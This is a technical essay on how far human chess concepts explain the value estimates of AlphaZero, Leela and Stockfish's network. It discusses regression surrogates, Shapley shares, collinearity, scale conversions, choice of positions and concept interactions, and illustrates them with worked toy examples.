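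The most important is the scale. Centipawn scores have no fixed upper limit, whereas AlphaZero's value stays between −1 and +1. The chess site Lichess converts centipawns s into a winning chance p with a formula that Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, gives as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368·s))

With this formula, going from 0 to 300 centipawns raises the winning chance from 50% to 75%, while going from 800 to 1,100 raises it only from 95% to 98%. A regression on centipawns treats a 300-centipawn error the same in both ranges, so it gives a lot of credit to concepts that predict the size of a winning margin, even though that size barely affects AlphaZero's value estimate.

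Stockfish's network also has a shortcut from its first layer to the final score, which adds up learned values for pieces on squares. That sum is close to what a material term measures, so a linear surrogate can easily imitate this part of the score. AlphaZero's network has twenty blocks of layers before its value head and no such shortcut, so its value may be harder to imitate with a weighted sum. But Stockfish's network was trained on positions that the Leela team supplied, so its evaluations may resemble Leela's more than its size suggests. It's therefore hard to say whether the figure for Leela would be above or below 50%.

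King safety had a substantial weight in the AlphaZero regression by the end of training, but its share in Stockfish's network is about 2%. The two results don't contradict each other because they measure different things. The first is a weight on a bounded scale, using Stockfish 8's formula, and the second is a share of centipawn variance, using version 14.1's. If Stockfish's small network can evaluate attacks better than the handcrafted formula called "king safety", even though that formula barely predicts the network's score, AlphaZero's much larger network presumably can too.

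### Newer Stockfish networks

The same comparison is harder with current versions, because the developers removed the handcrafted evaluation in 2023. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) reproduces their message about the removal, which mentions an old hope that the handcrafted code might lead to new inputs for the network. That did not happen in five releases. This is weak evidence that the handcrafted terms contained little the network couldn't learn by itself, though it may only mean that nobody found a fast enough way to feed them in. By then the handcrafted evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to *SF wiki exploration*, a difference at which the stronger side scores about 81% of the points.

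The networks have changed in ways that probably affect the shares. According to its release notes, Stockfish 15.1 ties a score of +1 to the likelihood of winning instead of the value of a pawn, so centipawns don't mean the same thing before and after that release. Stockfish 16.1 added a second, smaller network to quickly score positions that are easy to evaluate. Stockfish 18 added threats to the network's inputs, and Stockfish 19 removed the redundant ones. The threats share of 0.004 from version 14.1 might well be different for a network that takes threats as inputs.

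Someone could still run a new regression by computing the thirteen terms with an old version of Stockfish, scoring the same positions with a new version, and fitting the scores to the terms.

Spinnato computed Shapley values for the newer Stockfish 17.1, but for individual pieces, not concepts. He removed different combinations of pieces from a position, always keeping the kings, had Stockfish score each resulting position, and credited each piece with its average effect on White's winning chance. If a resulting position was illegal, he switched the side to move, and if it was still illegal, he scored it as a draw. In one example, a black rook shut in by pawns got a value of 0.32, while White's free rook got 0.56.

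These values can't be used to calculate a new share of variance explained, because by construction they add up to the engine's score in every position. They would do so even for an engine that evaluated badly. They also describe an evaluation that includes search, since Stockfish had 5 seconds for the original position and 0.1 seconds for each altered one. Spinnato warns that a piece's value isn't the change in score from removing it, because the value is an average over many boards that could never arise from the game.

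His method can still show where two engines differ. In a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Stockfish 17.1 and Leela both rated White's position as better. Stockfish 17.1 gave White's advanced rook a much higher value than Black's queen in the corner, while Leela gave the two about equal values.

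## How collinearity, scale and the choice of positions change the percentage

The figure of 50% for Stockfish's network depends on several choices that Pálsson and Björnsson made. They tried to explain the network's score in centipawns with thirteen handcrafted terms, using positions from a dataset that Leela had generated. Other choices could have produced a much higher or lower percentage for the same network, and the same would be true of any figure for AlphaZero or Leela. Small examples with invented numbers show how large these effects can be.

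### Concepts that overlap

Suppose a network's value estimate, over some set of positions, has a correlation of 0.6 with material and 0.5 with mobility, and material and mobility have a correlation of 0.7 with each other (all three numbers are invented). The two naturally overlap somewhat because mobility counts the squares that pieces attack, so a player who loses a rook also loses the squares it attacked.

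A regression on one concept has an R² equal to the squared correlation, which is 0.36 for material and 0.25 for mobility. For a regression on both, divide the value and the concepts by their standard deviations. The least-squares weights w₁ for material and w₂ for mobility then satisfy

w₁ + 0.7·w₂ = 0.6

0.7·w₁ + w₂ = 0.5

The weights are w₁ = (0.6 − 0.7 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.49 and w₂ = (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.16. The joint R² is the sum of each weight times its concept's correlation with the value: 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.37.

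Mobility explains 25% of the variance by itself but adds only about 1 percentage point to a model that already contains material. Together they explain 37%, of which about 12 points can be explained only by material, 1 point only by mobility, and 24 points by either one.

The Shapley share averages over the two orders. If material enters first, it gets 0.36 and mobility gets 0.01. If mobility enters first, it gets 0.25 and material gets 0.12. The averages are 0.24 for material and 0.13 for mobility, which add up to the joint R². With two concepts, this amounts to splitting the 24 shared points equally. For n concepts the formula is

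share of i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ R²(S and i) − R²(S) ]

where S runs over every set of concepts that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of concepts in it. The factor in front is the fraction of orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before i.

Thirteen terms can enter the model in 6.2 billion orders, so Pálsson and Björnsson sampled the orders. But the terms form only 8,192 sets, and the R² of a least-squares fit on any set can be calculated from the correlations among the terms and the score. A computer could do the exact calculation very quickly, and the result would show whether the shares add up to the R² of the full model, which theirs don't. Sampling becomes necessary for longer lists, such as the 116 concepts that McGrath and colleagues wrote themselves.

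Several of Stockfish's terms overlap heavily. Its material term depends on where the pieces stand as well as how many there are, so it shares information with the terms for knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Piece counts reproduce most of the material term, and imbalance is a function of the same counts. In the extreme case, version 14.1's thirteen terms add up exactly to its total, so a surrogate that included the total as well as its parts would have no unique weights. Adding 0.1 to the weight on the total and subtracting 0.1 from the weight on every part gives the same prediction in every position. The same problem arises if a surrogate contains White's mobility, Black's mobility and the difference between them. In both cases R² stays the same, and only the division of credit among the terms becomes arbitrary.

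Overlap between concepts can also make a helpful concept look harmful. If the correlation between material and mobility in the example were 0.85 instead of 0.7, with the other two correlations unchanged, mobility's weight would be (0.5 − 0.85 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.85²), or about −0.04. The weight is negative whenever the correlation between the two concepts exceeds 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. The slightly negative weight on imbalance in the AlphaZero regression could easily have the same cause.

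More data doesn't help much in deciding how to credit the part of the value that either concept could predict. With 100,000 independent positions and the original correlations, each weight in the example already has a standard error below 0.004. Statisticians often treat collinearity by penalizing the weights, but the penalties they use behave differently in the example.

| Method | Material | Mobility | R² of the model |
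|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares weights | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Ridge weights, penalty 0.5 × sum of squared weights | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Lasso weights, penalty 0.6 × sum of absolute weights | 0.30 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Shapley shares | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Ridge regression penalises squared weights, so two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large and one small, and the weights of overlapping concepts move towards each other. The lasso penalises absolute weights and tends to keep one concept and drop the other. Here it drops mobility, which explains a quarter of the variance by itself, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the network ignores mobility. Both penalties are useful for prediction when there are many concepts and few positions, but they are poor ways to assign credit because the credit each concept gets changes with the size of the penalty.

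Shapley shares don't depend on a penalty, but they measure how much a concept helps predict the evaluation, and a concept can help without influencing the network at all. In the toy network described earlier, the value depended on an extra pawn and not on the bishop pair, and the two had a correlation of 0.6. The bishop pair explains 0.36 of the variance alone and nothing more once the pawn is included, so its Shapley share is 0.18. The joint regression correctly gives it a weight of zero, but only because the pawn is also on the list of concepts.

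The shares also depend on how finely the list of concepts is divided. Suppose the surrogate in the main example includes an exact copy of the material label. Its predictions stay the same, but mobility's Shapley share falls from 0.13 to 0.09, because at least one material label now comes before mobility in two thirds of the orders. The combined share of the two material labels rises from 0.24 to 0.28. A list with separate entries for material, imbalance and five piece counts would favour material in the same way. It would be better to group all the labels that describe which pieces remain and compute a single share for the group.

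Collinearity is mainly a problem for statements about a single concept, such as "king safety explains 2%". It doesn't distort the joint percentage for the whole list, but that percentage depends on the scale of the target and the choice of positions.

### A bounded target and an unbounded one

Suppose a network's value is exactly the tanh of a sum of human concepts, so the concepts explain it completely. In five positions the sums (again invented) are −4, −1, 0, 1 and 4, so the values are −0.999, −0.762, 0, 0.762 and 0.999. The best straight line through these points has a slope of 0.28. It predicts 0.28 where the value is 0.762, and 1.12 where the value is 0.999, which is above the 1 that means a certain win. Its R² is 0.84.

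A straight line fitted here leaves 16% of the variance unexplained, which could be mistaken for the effect of concepts without a name. The gap comes entirely from fitting a straight line to a tanh curve, and its size depends on how many positions are already decided. With sums of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the same network and the same kind of line give an R² of 0.99, because tanh is nearly straight in that range.

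McGrath and colleagues avoided this by putting the concept sum inside a tanh. An alternative is to undo the tanh on the value and fit a straight line to the result, but this exaggerates small differences near the ends of the scale. A value of 0.999 becomes 3.8 and a value of 0.9999 becomes 5.0, although the position is winning either way.

Centipawns cause the same difficulty. In an invented example, two surrogate models predict the evaluations of five positions scored at −1,500, −100, 0, 100 and 1,500 centipawns. Model A is right about the three close positions but predicts only ±700 for the two decided ones. Model B is right about the decided positions but gets the sign wrong for the two at ±100. The table gives each model's R² on the centipawn scale and after Lichess's conversion to an expected result.

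| Surrogate | R² in centipawns | R² in expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: margins of decided positions too small | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Model B: wrong side ahead in close positions | 0.98 | 0.87 |

The two scales rank the models in opposite orders. Most chess players would prefer Model A, which is never wrong about who is better.

An engine's play doesn't show which scale is right. According to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo, centipawns are particular to one program, and a program may rescale its evaluations in any way that preserves the order of the moves. An engine that picks moves only by comparing scores would play identically after such a rescaling, but the share of variance that human concepts explain could change a lot. A rank correlation would stay the same because it uses only the order of the scores. AlphaZero can't be rescaled this freely, because its search averages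 values, and averages depend on the scale.

Linear rescaling of the evaluation doesn't change R². For example, some programs report an expected score between 0 and 1, the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. This score equals (v + 1) / 2, where v is the evaluation on a scale from −1 to 1, so it gives the same R² as v. Only a nonlinear conversion, such as the one from centipawns to expected results, changes the percentage.

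### Converting centipawns to expected results

The formula that Spinnato took from Lichess, stretched to AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, turns a winning chance p at a score of s centipawns into

2p − 1 = tanh(0.00184·s)

Lichess converts an engine's centipawn score into winning chances with a formula of the same form as the AlphaZero surrogate. The score is the only concept, its weight is fixed at 0.00184 per centipawn, and there is no constant. Lichess uses the result to label inaccuracies and blunders.

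The constant comes from human games. A contributor who publishes as snowballsh describes fitting it to 75,000 data points from games between players rated at least 2300, with time controls of eight minutes or more. The curve therefore describes how often strong human players convert an advantage. AlphaZero's value estimate forecasts games between two copies of AlphaZero with search, which presumably convert the same advantage more often. Player strength also affects results in human games. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a Lichess article that compares the formula with about 4,500 recent games, uses only games with a player above 2500 and a rating difference below 50 points, so that a stronger player's edge doesn't distort the results.

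Stockfish's own scale is much steeper than Lichess's. According to a Lichess forum post, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, Stockfish's documentation equates an advantage of 1.00 with a 50% chance of winning, a draw in nearly all other games and almost no losses. On a scale from −1 to 1, that makes the expected result about 0.5, while Lichess's formula gives 0.18. At an advantage of 4.00, a tanh curve through Stockfish's point would give 0.98, while Lichess's formula gives 0.63. If many positions in a study were decided, a straight-line fit would do worse on the steeper curve, because more of its values would be close to 1 or −1. The conversion also has to match the engine's version, since Stockfish tied its scores to winning chances only after the version that Pálsson and Björnsson used.

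Leela's network outputs an expected result, and any centipawn score that Leela displays is converted from it, so a regression on Leela should use the original value. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) converted Stockfish's scores to Leela's range of −1 to +1 but still warned against directly comparing differences in Stockfish's evaluation with differences in Leela's.

Draws add another choice of target. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go, estimated the probability of winning because it assumed games without draws. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues replaced this with the expected outcome. Some newer chess networks output separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes one such network. Its search combines the three probabilities into an expected value when needed, but training keeps the draw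 probability.

The expected result is the win probability minus the loss probability, so it doesn't show how sharp a position is. A level endgame with win, draw and loss probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5% has a value of 0, and so does a mutual attack with 45%, 10% and 45%. If both kings are in equal danger, Stockfish's White-minus-Black king safety score is also 0, and a surrogate fitted to the expected result can treat the two positions alike without error. The same surrogate fitted to the win probability would miss a gap of 40 percentage points, although human players have words for the difference between the positions.

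### Absolute and squared error

Percentages also depend on how a study adds up the errors. R² uses squares. One could instead report by how much the surrogate reduces the average absolute error, compared with always guessing the median. If the values and the residuals both follow a bell curve, this reduction is

1 − √(1 − R²)

An R² of 0.75 corresponds to a 50% reduction in root-mean-square error, and the R² of 0.497 for Stockfish's network corresponds to a reduction of about 29%. Both measures describe the same fit, but R² makes human concepts look more important.

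The choice of positions also affects the weights. Unfinished exchanges are a likely reason why McGrath and colleagues got piece values that were too low when they used squared error. Suppose that one side is a knight up in ten positions. In nine of them the value is 0.6, and in the tenth the opponent is about to take a knight back and the value is 0. Squared error fits the mean, 0.54, and absolute error fits the median, 0.6. If the model predicts the value as the tanh of the knight's weight, that weight is 0.60 with squared error and 0.69 with absolute error. The one unfinished exchange therefore lowers the squared-error weight by 13%. Fitting only to quiet positions would remove such cases.

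### Easy and hard collections of positions

R² depends on how much the positions vary, so the same surrogate for the same network can have a very different R² on two collections of positions, even if its typical error is the same size in both. Suppose its errors have a variance of 0.05 in each collection, which means that it is typically off by about 0.22. In one collection the positions differ widely in material and king safety, and the concepts contribute a variance of 0.20 to the value, so R² is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80. In the other the positions are all fairly level, and the concepts contribute a variance of only 0.01, so R² is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05), or about 0.17.

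A low percentage on balanced positions therefore doesn't show that a network stops relying on human concepts when play becomes subtle. That may also happen, but detecting it requires comparing the size of the errors. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) has language models write chess features as short programs, then fits a model on those features to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances. On 1,000 held-out Lichess positions, it reports the root mean square error, which measures error size in the units of the target, and the correlation. Correlation would be a poor substitute for R² because it ignores scale. If the true values average zero and every prediction is exactly twice the true value, the correlation is 1 but R² is 0.

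Selecting positions by their concepts changes R². McGrath and colleagues fitted piece values only on positions where at least one piece count differed between the sides. Suppose that material is level in half of all positions, and that in the other half one side is a pawn up, White as often as Black, which shifts the value by 0.4 in that side's favour. Suppose also that everything else contributes a variance of 0.05. Over all positions, material contributes a variance of 0.08 and R² is 0.62. Over only the positions with unequal material, it contributes 0.16 and R² is 0.76. The weight on a pawn is 0.4 in both cases, so the filter was a reasonable choice for estimating piece values, but an R² from those positions would have exaggerated how much of AlphaZero's value material explains in chess generally.

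Choosing positions by their engine score has a similar effect. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) fits a regularised linear model to Stockfish's centipawn scores from ten yes/no patterns at a time, using 200,000 winning and losing positions. Without level positions, the scores are widely spread, so even a crude model that can tell which side is winning would reach a good R². The study instead tests the models on pairs of continuations from the same position, one following Stockfish's best move and the other a worse move, and counts how often the model scores the better continuation higher.

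Continuations from one position are about the narrowest collection of positions possible, so a good R² over whole games is weak evidence of a good fit among them. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* reports a similar result. Models built on features from GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, were significantly worse at selecting moves, and the study concluded that good regression performance doesn't necessarily predict good move choices.

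### Human games, self-play and engine data

The regressions on AlphaZero used human games, while Pálsson and Björnsson used positions from Leela, and each source over-represents some kinds of position. Human players usually resign when they are clearly lost, so long endings with an extra queen are rare in databases of serious games. AlphaZero's self-play games probably contain more of them, because one in five is played to the end regardless of the network's evaluation. Amateur games on Lichess contain many blunders, so their evaluations vary widely.

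Strong players make few large mistakes, so most positions in a self-play game may be close to level. But self-play for training also contains deliberate randomness. In the runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, AlphaZero chose each side's first fifteen moves partly at random, favouring those the search had visited most, and added noise to the move probabilities. This produces positions that two players trying their best would not reach. It's hard to say without measuring whether self-play positions would give a higher or lower R² than human ones.

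The source of the positions also affects the residual. AlphaZero learned from positions that arise in its own games, so its value estimate may contain more error on an unusual structure from a human game. Concept labels can't predict that error, but it still lowers the percentage credited to human concepts. The fairest procedure would be to run the same surrogate on several collections and report the spread of the values and the typical error for each.

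A database of 100,000 games contains the starting position about 100,000 times. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing positions' FEN strings, which record the pieces, the side to move, castling rights and move counters, so the starting position counts once. The result describes the variety of positions that chess produces and gives less weight to the ones players meet most often. Since opening positions are mostly level, removing their copies probably widens the spread of evaluations and raises R² somewhat. If the comparison included the move counters, the same arrangement of pieces reached on move 12 in one game and on move 13 in another would still count as two positions.

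### Neighbouring moves in training and test sets

A test set should show how well a model does on positions it wasn't fitted to. But two positions one move apart in the same game are nearly identical. The pawn structure hardly changes, the material usually doesn't change, and the network gives both positions similar values. If one is in the fitting set and the other is in the test set, a flexible model can do well on the test by memorising.

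The review *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) describes how the value network of AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, overfitted when it learned from whole games, because successive positions are strongly correlated. DeepMind replaced the games with 30 million distinct positions from self-play. McGrath and colleagues took a similar precaution in training AlphaZero, using at most 30 positions per game on average. For their regressions, however, they drew the fitting and test sets at random from the pool of distinct positions, so one game could supply positions to both.

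Suppose that an engine's value has a variance of 0.20, of which concept labels explain 0.10. Another 0.06 comes from features that no label describes and that stay the same throughout a game, such as a blocked centre that favours one side. The remaining 0.04 changes from move to move. On new games, a surrogate can reach an R² of 0.50. If the fitting set contains other moves from the test games, a flexible surrogate can identify each game from its nearly constant labels and learn the advantage that the labels miss. Its R² on the test set could then approach 0.80, and the concepts would appear to explain the extra 0.30.

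The effect was almost certainly small in the AlphaZero regressions. The larger surrogate had six weights and a constant, far too few to memorise games. The fitting set also included few positions from each game. If a game lasts about 80 half-moves, 100,000 games contain 8 million positions, of which perhaps 7 million remain after removing duplicates. A fitting set of 100,000 is one position in 70, so only about 3% of the test positions would have a position from one half-move earlier or later in the fitting set.

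Pálsson and Björnsson describe no separate test set for their surrogate, but with thirteen terms and 100,000 independent positions, overfitting would raise an R² of 0.497 by less than 0.0001. Even if their positions held only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, the increase would be under 0.01. Leakage between training and test positions from the same game becomes a serious concern for models with thousands of parameters, such as large collections of decision trees. The remedy is to assign whole games to one set or the other.

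### How much two networks agree

A value estimate is a fixed function of the position, so a sufficiently complicated surrogate model could in principle reproduce all of it. It is less clear that an explanation in chess terms should. AlphaZero starts from random parameters, so a second run with a different random seed produces a somewhat different network. The differences between the two networks are accidents of training and hardly count as chess knowledge, whether or not humans have named them.

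Write the values of the two networks as v₁ = t + e₁ and v₂ = t + e₂, where t is the part they share and e₁ and e₂ are unrelated to it and to each other. If t has a variance of T and each e a variance of E, the correlation between the networks is

ρ = T / (T + E)

Suppose two networks' evaluations share a component t with variance T, and each network adds its own independent component with variance E. An explanation that captured t perfectly and nothing else would have an R² of T / (T + E) on either network, which equals the correlation ρ between their evaluations. With invented values of 0.225 for T and 0.025 for E, this ceiling is 0.90. A surrogate with an R² of 0.50 would then explain 0.50 / 0.90, or 56%, of the variance the networks share, assuming that everything it predicts is part of t.

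Predicting one network's value from the other's underestimates the ceiling. The best linear prediction has an R² of ρ², which is 0.81 here, because the second network's value includes quirks that the first doesn't share. A good set of concepts could therefore predict a network better than the other network does.

No published study seems to report the correlation between the value heads of two AlphaZero or Leela runs. McGrath and colleagues found that concept probes gave similar results on a second training run. They also found that in three runs, the probabilities for White's first move ended up about as spread out as if seven or eight moves were equally likely. But in the Ruy Lopez, two of four runs preferred 3…a6 and the other two preferred 3…Nf6. These comparisons concern the activations and the policy head, and networks that choose different moves may still agree closely on how good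 the position is.

Leela sometimes evaluates equivalent positions differently, and the size of these differences gives a rough idea of the smallest error to expect. In a position without pawns or castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board can't change the correct result. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* generated 200,000 such positions, evaluated each in its different orientations with a search of 400 nodes, and recorded the largest difference between the evaluations. That difference exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, 0.25 in 0.6% and 0.5 in 0.09%.

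Given these counts, the mean squared difference would be below 0.01 even if every difference were as large as its bracket allows. If the errors in two orientations are independent, each evaluation has an error variance of at most half that, or 0.005. Assuming a value variance of 0.25, this is at most 2% of the variance, so errors of this kind would lower the ceiling only slightly.

The true loss is probably larger. The check can't detect an error that is the same in every orientation. It also used values averaged over a search, and the study found that Leela is more consistent with more search: the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6 with eight times as many nodes. A single pass through the network, which a surrogate is meant to imitate, is therefore probably less consistent than these figures suggest.

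There is some direct evidence of errors in single-pass values. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that Leela's value head gave an average win probability of 21.6% to puzzles where the policy head misses the winning move, against 63.0% for puzzles the network solves. In 97% of the missed puzzles, the value head rated the position after the solution move more highly, so it detected the win one move later. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) trained AlphaZero on a game small enough to list every legal position and compared the network's values with the true ones. In many positions, the policy head picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

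Two networks could share the same errors, and their agreement would then overstate how much of the value is sound chess. The most informative comparison would use two networks of the same design trained on separate self-play games, since networks trained on the same games would also learn from the same accidents in those games. Fitting a surrogate to one network and testing it on the other would also help. If R² dropped from 0.50 on the first to 0.45 on the second, some of what the concepts had explained would be peculiar to the first network, for example an unusually high value for space.

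## Letting concepts interact

The surrogate models behind the figures for AlphaZero and Stockfish's network are weighted sums of concepts, so they give an open file the same value whether a player has two rooks or none. Part of the residual (what the weighted sum misses in a network's evaluation) may therefore come from adding concepts without letting them interact, rather than from concepts missing from the list.

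Suppose a player has a rook in half of all positions and that half of all positions, independently, have an open file. The network's value estimate rises by 0.3 if the player has a rook, and by another 0.2 if the rook also has an open file. An open file without a rook adds nothing. The best weighted sum of the two labels gives the rook 0.4, the open file 0.1 and a constant of −0.05. It adds 0.1 for an open file in every position, although the file is worth 0.2 to a player with a rook and nothing to a player without one. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one variable depends on another. Adding a third label, equal to 1 only when the player has both the rook and the open file, makes the model exact.

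Even without that label, the weighted sum has an R² of 0.94, because its error of 0.05 in every position is small compared with how much the values vary. A weighted sum can miss an interaction that any chess player would notice and still lose very little explained variance.

### Interactions inside Stockfish's terms

A surrogate built on Stockfish's handcrafted terms already includes many interactions, because the programmers wrote them into the formulas. The examples below are middlegame scores in the engine's internal units, taken from Debian's copy of the Stockfish 12 source code and from a 2022 version of Stockfish's *material.cpp*. Other versions use different constants.

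| Term | What the formula combines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rooks | A rook and the pawns on its file | 48 points if the file has no pawns, 19 if it has only enemy pawns |
| Imbalance | Pairs of piece counts | The bishop pair gains about 6 points per friendly pawn and loses about 13 if its owner has a queen |
| Space | Safe central squares and the number of friendly pieces | The same ten squares score about 105 with 16 pieces and 30 with 10 |
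| Passed pawns | How far the pawn has gone and whether its path is safe | A safe path adds 70 on the fourth rank and 595 on the seventh |
| King safety | The number of attackers and their combined weight, with other dangers added and the total then squared | Doubling the total from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the penalty from 244 to 976 |

Stockfish's king safety score also depends on whether the attacker has a queen. If not, the formula subtracts 873 from the danger total. This lowers the penalty from 976 to 310 when the total is 2,000, and from 244 to almost nothing when it is 1,000. A weighted sum that includes this score therefore already reflects whether the attacker has a queen.

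Blending middlegame and endgame scores makes every term depend on the phase of the game, sometimes in ways the programmers didn't want. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20170518-0119* (2017) reproduces a programmer's explanation of one such case. King danger counted only in the middlegame score, so exchanging pieces on the far side of the board shifted the blend towards the endgame and reduced the penalty, although the attack was as strong as before. To correct this, the programmer also counted a fraction of the danger in the endgame score.

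The imbalance term is the clearest case of a formula built from interactions. Its inventor, Tord Romstad, explained it in 2010 in Stoesser's forum thread *Stockfish - material balance/imbalance evaluation*. With B white bishops and b black ones, the expression

0.25 · (B(B − 1) − b(b − 1))

adds half a pawn for a pair of bishops and nothing for a single bishop, which no weighted sum of piece counts can do. Romstad then gave every pair of piece types its own coefficient. He said the result never worked as well as he had hoped. In the same thread, Stoesser got an estimate of perhaps 15 Elo from the developer Joona Kiiski, and Marco Costalba, who worked on the tuning, said that changing the coefficients made almost no difference to results. Pairwise effects between pieces are familiar to every strong player, but this way of scoring them added little strength.

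Whether something counts as an interaction depends on the list of concepts. For example, "rook on an open file" can be a single concept on one list and the product of two concepts on another, so any estimate of how much interactions contribute holds only for a particular list.

### A ladder of surrogate models

To find out how much of the residual comes from adding, one can keep the labels, target and positions fixed and fit a series of increasingly flexible models. With Stockfish 14.1's thirteen terms c₁ to c₁₃ and a number g for the game phase, the series could look like this:

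| Model | Formula | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | b + Σ wᵢcᵢ | 14 |
| Weighted sum inside tanh | tanh(b + Σ wᵢcᵢ) | 14 |
| Weights that change with the phase | tanh(b + a·g + Σ (wᵢ + uᵢg)cᵢ) | 28 |
| All pairs, with g as a fourteenth label | tanh(b + Σ wᵢcᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼcᵢcⱼ) | 106 |
| Boosted trees or a small neural network | Almost any function of the labels | Often thousands |

The second step accounts for values flattening near a certain win or loss, an effect unrelated to missing concepts. The third lets a concept such as a passed pawn matter more as pieces leave the board. Stockfish's labels already include phase weights, so this step tests whether the network changes the concepts' weights differently from Stockfish. The fourth lets every pair of concepts interact.

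Boosted trees are many decision trees added together. Each tree sorts positions using a few yes/no questions, such as "is the king safety score below −1?", and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If each tree uses only one question, a concept's effect can be nonlinear but can't depend on other concepts. Comparing this model with one whose trees use two questions shows how much pairwise interactions add beyond those nonlinear effects.

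Suppose the tanh model has an R² of 0.60 on new games and the best flexible model reaches 0.75 (invented numbers). Then 0.15 of the missing 0.40, or 38%, comes from combining the labels too simply, and the other 0.25 comes from things the labels don't capture, including the network's own errors. No function of the same labels could recover that 0.25, because the best one can only predict the average evaluation of all positions that share those labels.

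This reading assumes that the flexible model has had enough data. If its R² on new games is still rising as the fitting set grows, some of the 0.25 may turn out to be interactions. A high score on the fitting data doesn't show that the model has had enough. *SAILS* (2026) uses additive surrogates to find interactions in machine-learning models. Its surrogates fit their own data almost perfectly, and only very slightly worse when the data contained interactions too complex for their form. The paper notes that such scores can't detect overfitting.

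There is some reason to expect modest gains from the third step. Suppose that a concept's weight is w(1 − s) in half of all positions and w(1 + s) in the other half, and that the label averages zero and varies equally in both. A plain weighted sum has to use w everywhere, and it misses this fraction of the variance that the concept produces:

s² / (1 + s²)

If an extra pawn counts 50% more in endgames than in middlegames, s is 0.2 and the loss is about 4%. A loss of half would require an s of 1, which means that the concept has no weight in half of positions and double weight in the rest. Material makes up more than half of what the thirteen terms explain in Stockfish's network, and its weight surely never varies that much, so phase-dependent weights alone probably can't account for most of the missing 50%. King safety might well matter in some positions and not in others, so its share could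 rise a good deal.

### Labels that describe the whole board

The ladder fails if the labels are too detailed. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 yes/no labels, which describe the position completely apart from details such as castling rights and the side to move. *Generalized Multi-Linear Models for Sufficient Dimension Reduction on Tensor Valued Predictors* (2025) encodes positions this way to relate them to Stockfish's scores. Stockfish's own network computes its score from similar labels, so it predicts that score perfectly. Another large enough model fitted to such labels could approach an R² of 1, but it would be as hard to understand as Stockfish's network.

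R² therefore has to be read alongside the simplicity of the explanation. A model of 106 numbers that reaches 0.65 may be a better explanation than 5,000 trees that reach 0.75, because a player could look up which pairs of concepts matter and check them against games. Good chess evaluation may be complicated, in which case preferring short formulas creates part of the residual. But players have named only a limited number of interactions. "Bad bishop", for example, is a name for a bishop combined with its own pawns on squares of its colour. Nobody has a name for what 5,000 trees compute together, even if every question in them uses a familiar term. It seems fair to credit human concepts with the named interactions but not with everything the trees compute, although the line between the two is blurry.

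A study of the value of individual pieces found that information about the whole board improved predictions much more than a more flexible model did. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) defined a piece's value as the change in Stockfish 17's score when that piece is removed. They computed about 12 million such values from 2023 grandmaster games and trained neural networks to predict them. Three networks that received only the piece's type, colour and square had average errors of 78.2, 78.0 and 78.1 centipawns on held-out games, although one had an extra layer and another had extra inputs derived from the square. Adding a summary of the whole board reduced the error to 65.5.

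The summary made the predictions depend on context. For two positions with a black bishop on g7, the better network predicted that the bishop was worth 453 centipawns to Black where White's pawns blocked it and 950 where it took part in an attack. The simpler networks could only give 539 for both. The summary is a list of 512 numbers from another neural network, not a set of chess concepts, so the predictions show that a bishop's value depends on its surroundings but not which surroundings matter. The better network's error was also much lower on its own training games, at 52.9, so it had probably memorised some of them.

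Good labels can help even when they add no information. In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2024) added inputs such as the material difference and whether the bishops stand on opposite colours, all of which a network could compute from the piece positions. Adding these inputs and removing two old ones gained about 100 Elo. For the ladder, this suggests that trees fitted to 768 raw labels could do worse than a short formula on good concepts when data is limited, even though the raw labels in principle contain all the necessary information.

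### Piece values that change with the position

The most direct published evidence that concepts interact in a chess network concerns the phase of the game. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson found that in both of Stockfish's evaluations, the gap in value between a pawn and the other pieces shrank as the game went on. They suggest that pawns become more active in the endgame, where one extra pawn often decides the result. Players already knew that piece values change during a game. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman's 2022 system, as Tang and colleagues describe it, has different piece values depending on whether queens are on the board.

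Stockfish's network can treat phases of the game quite differently because the number of pieces decides which of eight sub-networks computes the score. Pálsson and Björnsson show that concepts interact with phase in the network, but they don't report how much the fit improves when the weights depend on the phase.

Spinnato's work on Stockfish 17.1 shows that a piece's contribution to the evaluation depends on the other pieces on the board. In one position, Black's trapped rook gets 0.32 and White's free rook gets 0.56, whereas a surrogate that only counts pieces would cancel them out. In an open endgame, the bishop gets 0.36 and the knight 0.26, but in an endgame where the bishop's own pawns hem it in, the bishop gets 0.27 and the knight 0.40. In another position, a white pawn counts 0.16 in Black's favour because it blocks White's own mating attack.

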